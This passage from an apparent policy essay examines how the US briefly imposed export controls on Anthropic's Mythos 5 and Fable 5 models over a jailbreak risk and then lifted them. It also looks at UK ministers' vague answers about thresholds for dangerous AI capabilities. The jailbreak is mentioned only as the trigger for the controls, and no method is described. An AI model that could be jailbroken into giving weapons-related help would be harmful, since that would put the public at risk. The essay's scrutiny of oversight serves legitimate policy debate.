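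The reversal is just as hard to interpret. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls completely. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

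Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, adds that the department had reviewed the security concerns. But the parts of Lutnick's letter that Reuters quoted contain promises and no test results. In 18 days the administration went from treating the risk as intolerable to treating it as acceptable. The models may have become safer, or officials may have decided that the restriction did more harm than they first thought. Members of Congress needed to know which explanation was correct before they could judge either decision.

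The episode suggests that putting elected politicians in charge is not enough. Officials who answered to an elected president made the decision, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But apart from who gave the order, the administration answered none of the committee's four questions at the time. It had published no limit in advance, it did not release its evidence, and Anthropic's main way to challenge the order seems to have been negotiating with the people who issued it.

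The law was also a poor fit. Reddie points out that Congress wrote export controls for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas a frontier model usually stays on American computers while people abroad use it over the internet. The controls also led the government to choose who could use a model. OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

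A regulator like the one the Commons committee wants could have acted just as quickly if it already had a limit to enforce. It would also have had to say what Anthropic must do to get the models back. Kratsios's approach might have helped too, because with an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, officials could have compared Fable 5 with its competitors in days.

Anthropic decided that the remaining risk was acceptable in Britain when it released the two models, and the US Commerce Department then decided that it wasn't. The British government had no part in either decision, although AISI had tested both models before they were widely available. When a peer asked whether the controls would end if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, the minister said it was not for her to discuss American export decisions. British law would not have let her keep the models available, but with a power like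 the one the other peer proposed, the government could at least have judged the risk itself before the models went on sale.

### Asking ministers about thresholds

On 2 January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had established thresholds for dangerous weapons-related abilities in frontier models. Narayan replied on 14 January without answering yes or no (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

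He wrote that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence together managed the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that this included "defining thresholds for harm". His own department, then responsible for AISI, did not set thresholds for risks that other departments managed. He added that AISI's research helped those departments act on evidence.

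An MP could learn from this answer that AISI does not decide which abilities are too dangerous, at least for weapons. Its scientists instead supply evidence to people elsewhere in government, roughly as the select committee later recommended. The answer also lists the four departments to ask next.

Narayan's answer leaves out most of what Parliament would need to hold anyone to account. An MP still could not tell whether a threshold existed, which department had the final say, or what the government would do if a model crossed the threshold. Narayan wrote of thresholds for harm, while the MP had asked about abilities. AISI can test whether a model helps a novice plan how to produce a toxin, but someone has to decide how much help would create an unacceptable risk of harm. With responsibility split between several departments, each may have assumed that another had made that decision.

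There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed threshold for biological weapons might show a would-be attacker which steps the government considers hardest. But the government could say that a threshold exists and name the minister in charge without helping anyone build a weapon. It could give the figures themselves to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

MPs had asked for something similar in 2024, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the government to state what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it (Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, also called in December 2025 for binding international "tripwires" for very powerful models (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules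 as UK lags*). In November 2026 the business committee, which had just questioned senior officials about AI safety, still listed thresholds as missing. Either the four departments have none or the committee could not find them.

Without a published government limit on acceptable risk, the most detailed public thresholds are the ones developers write for themselves. A company can change its thresholds when a competitor gets ahead.

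The government should now find it easier to give a clear answer. Narayan attends Cabinet and works partly in the Cabinet Office, one of the four departments he named in January. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI can also bring the other three departments together and settle disagreements between them. He has not said whether the committee will set thresholds, and an MP could ask him that as another yes-or-no question.
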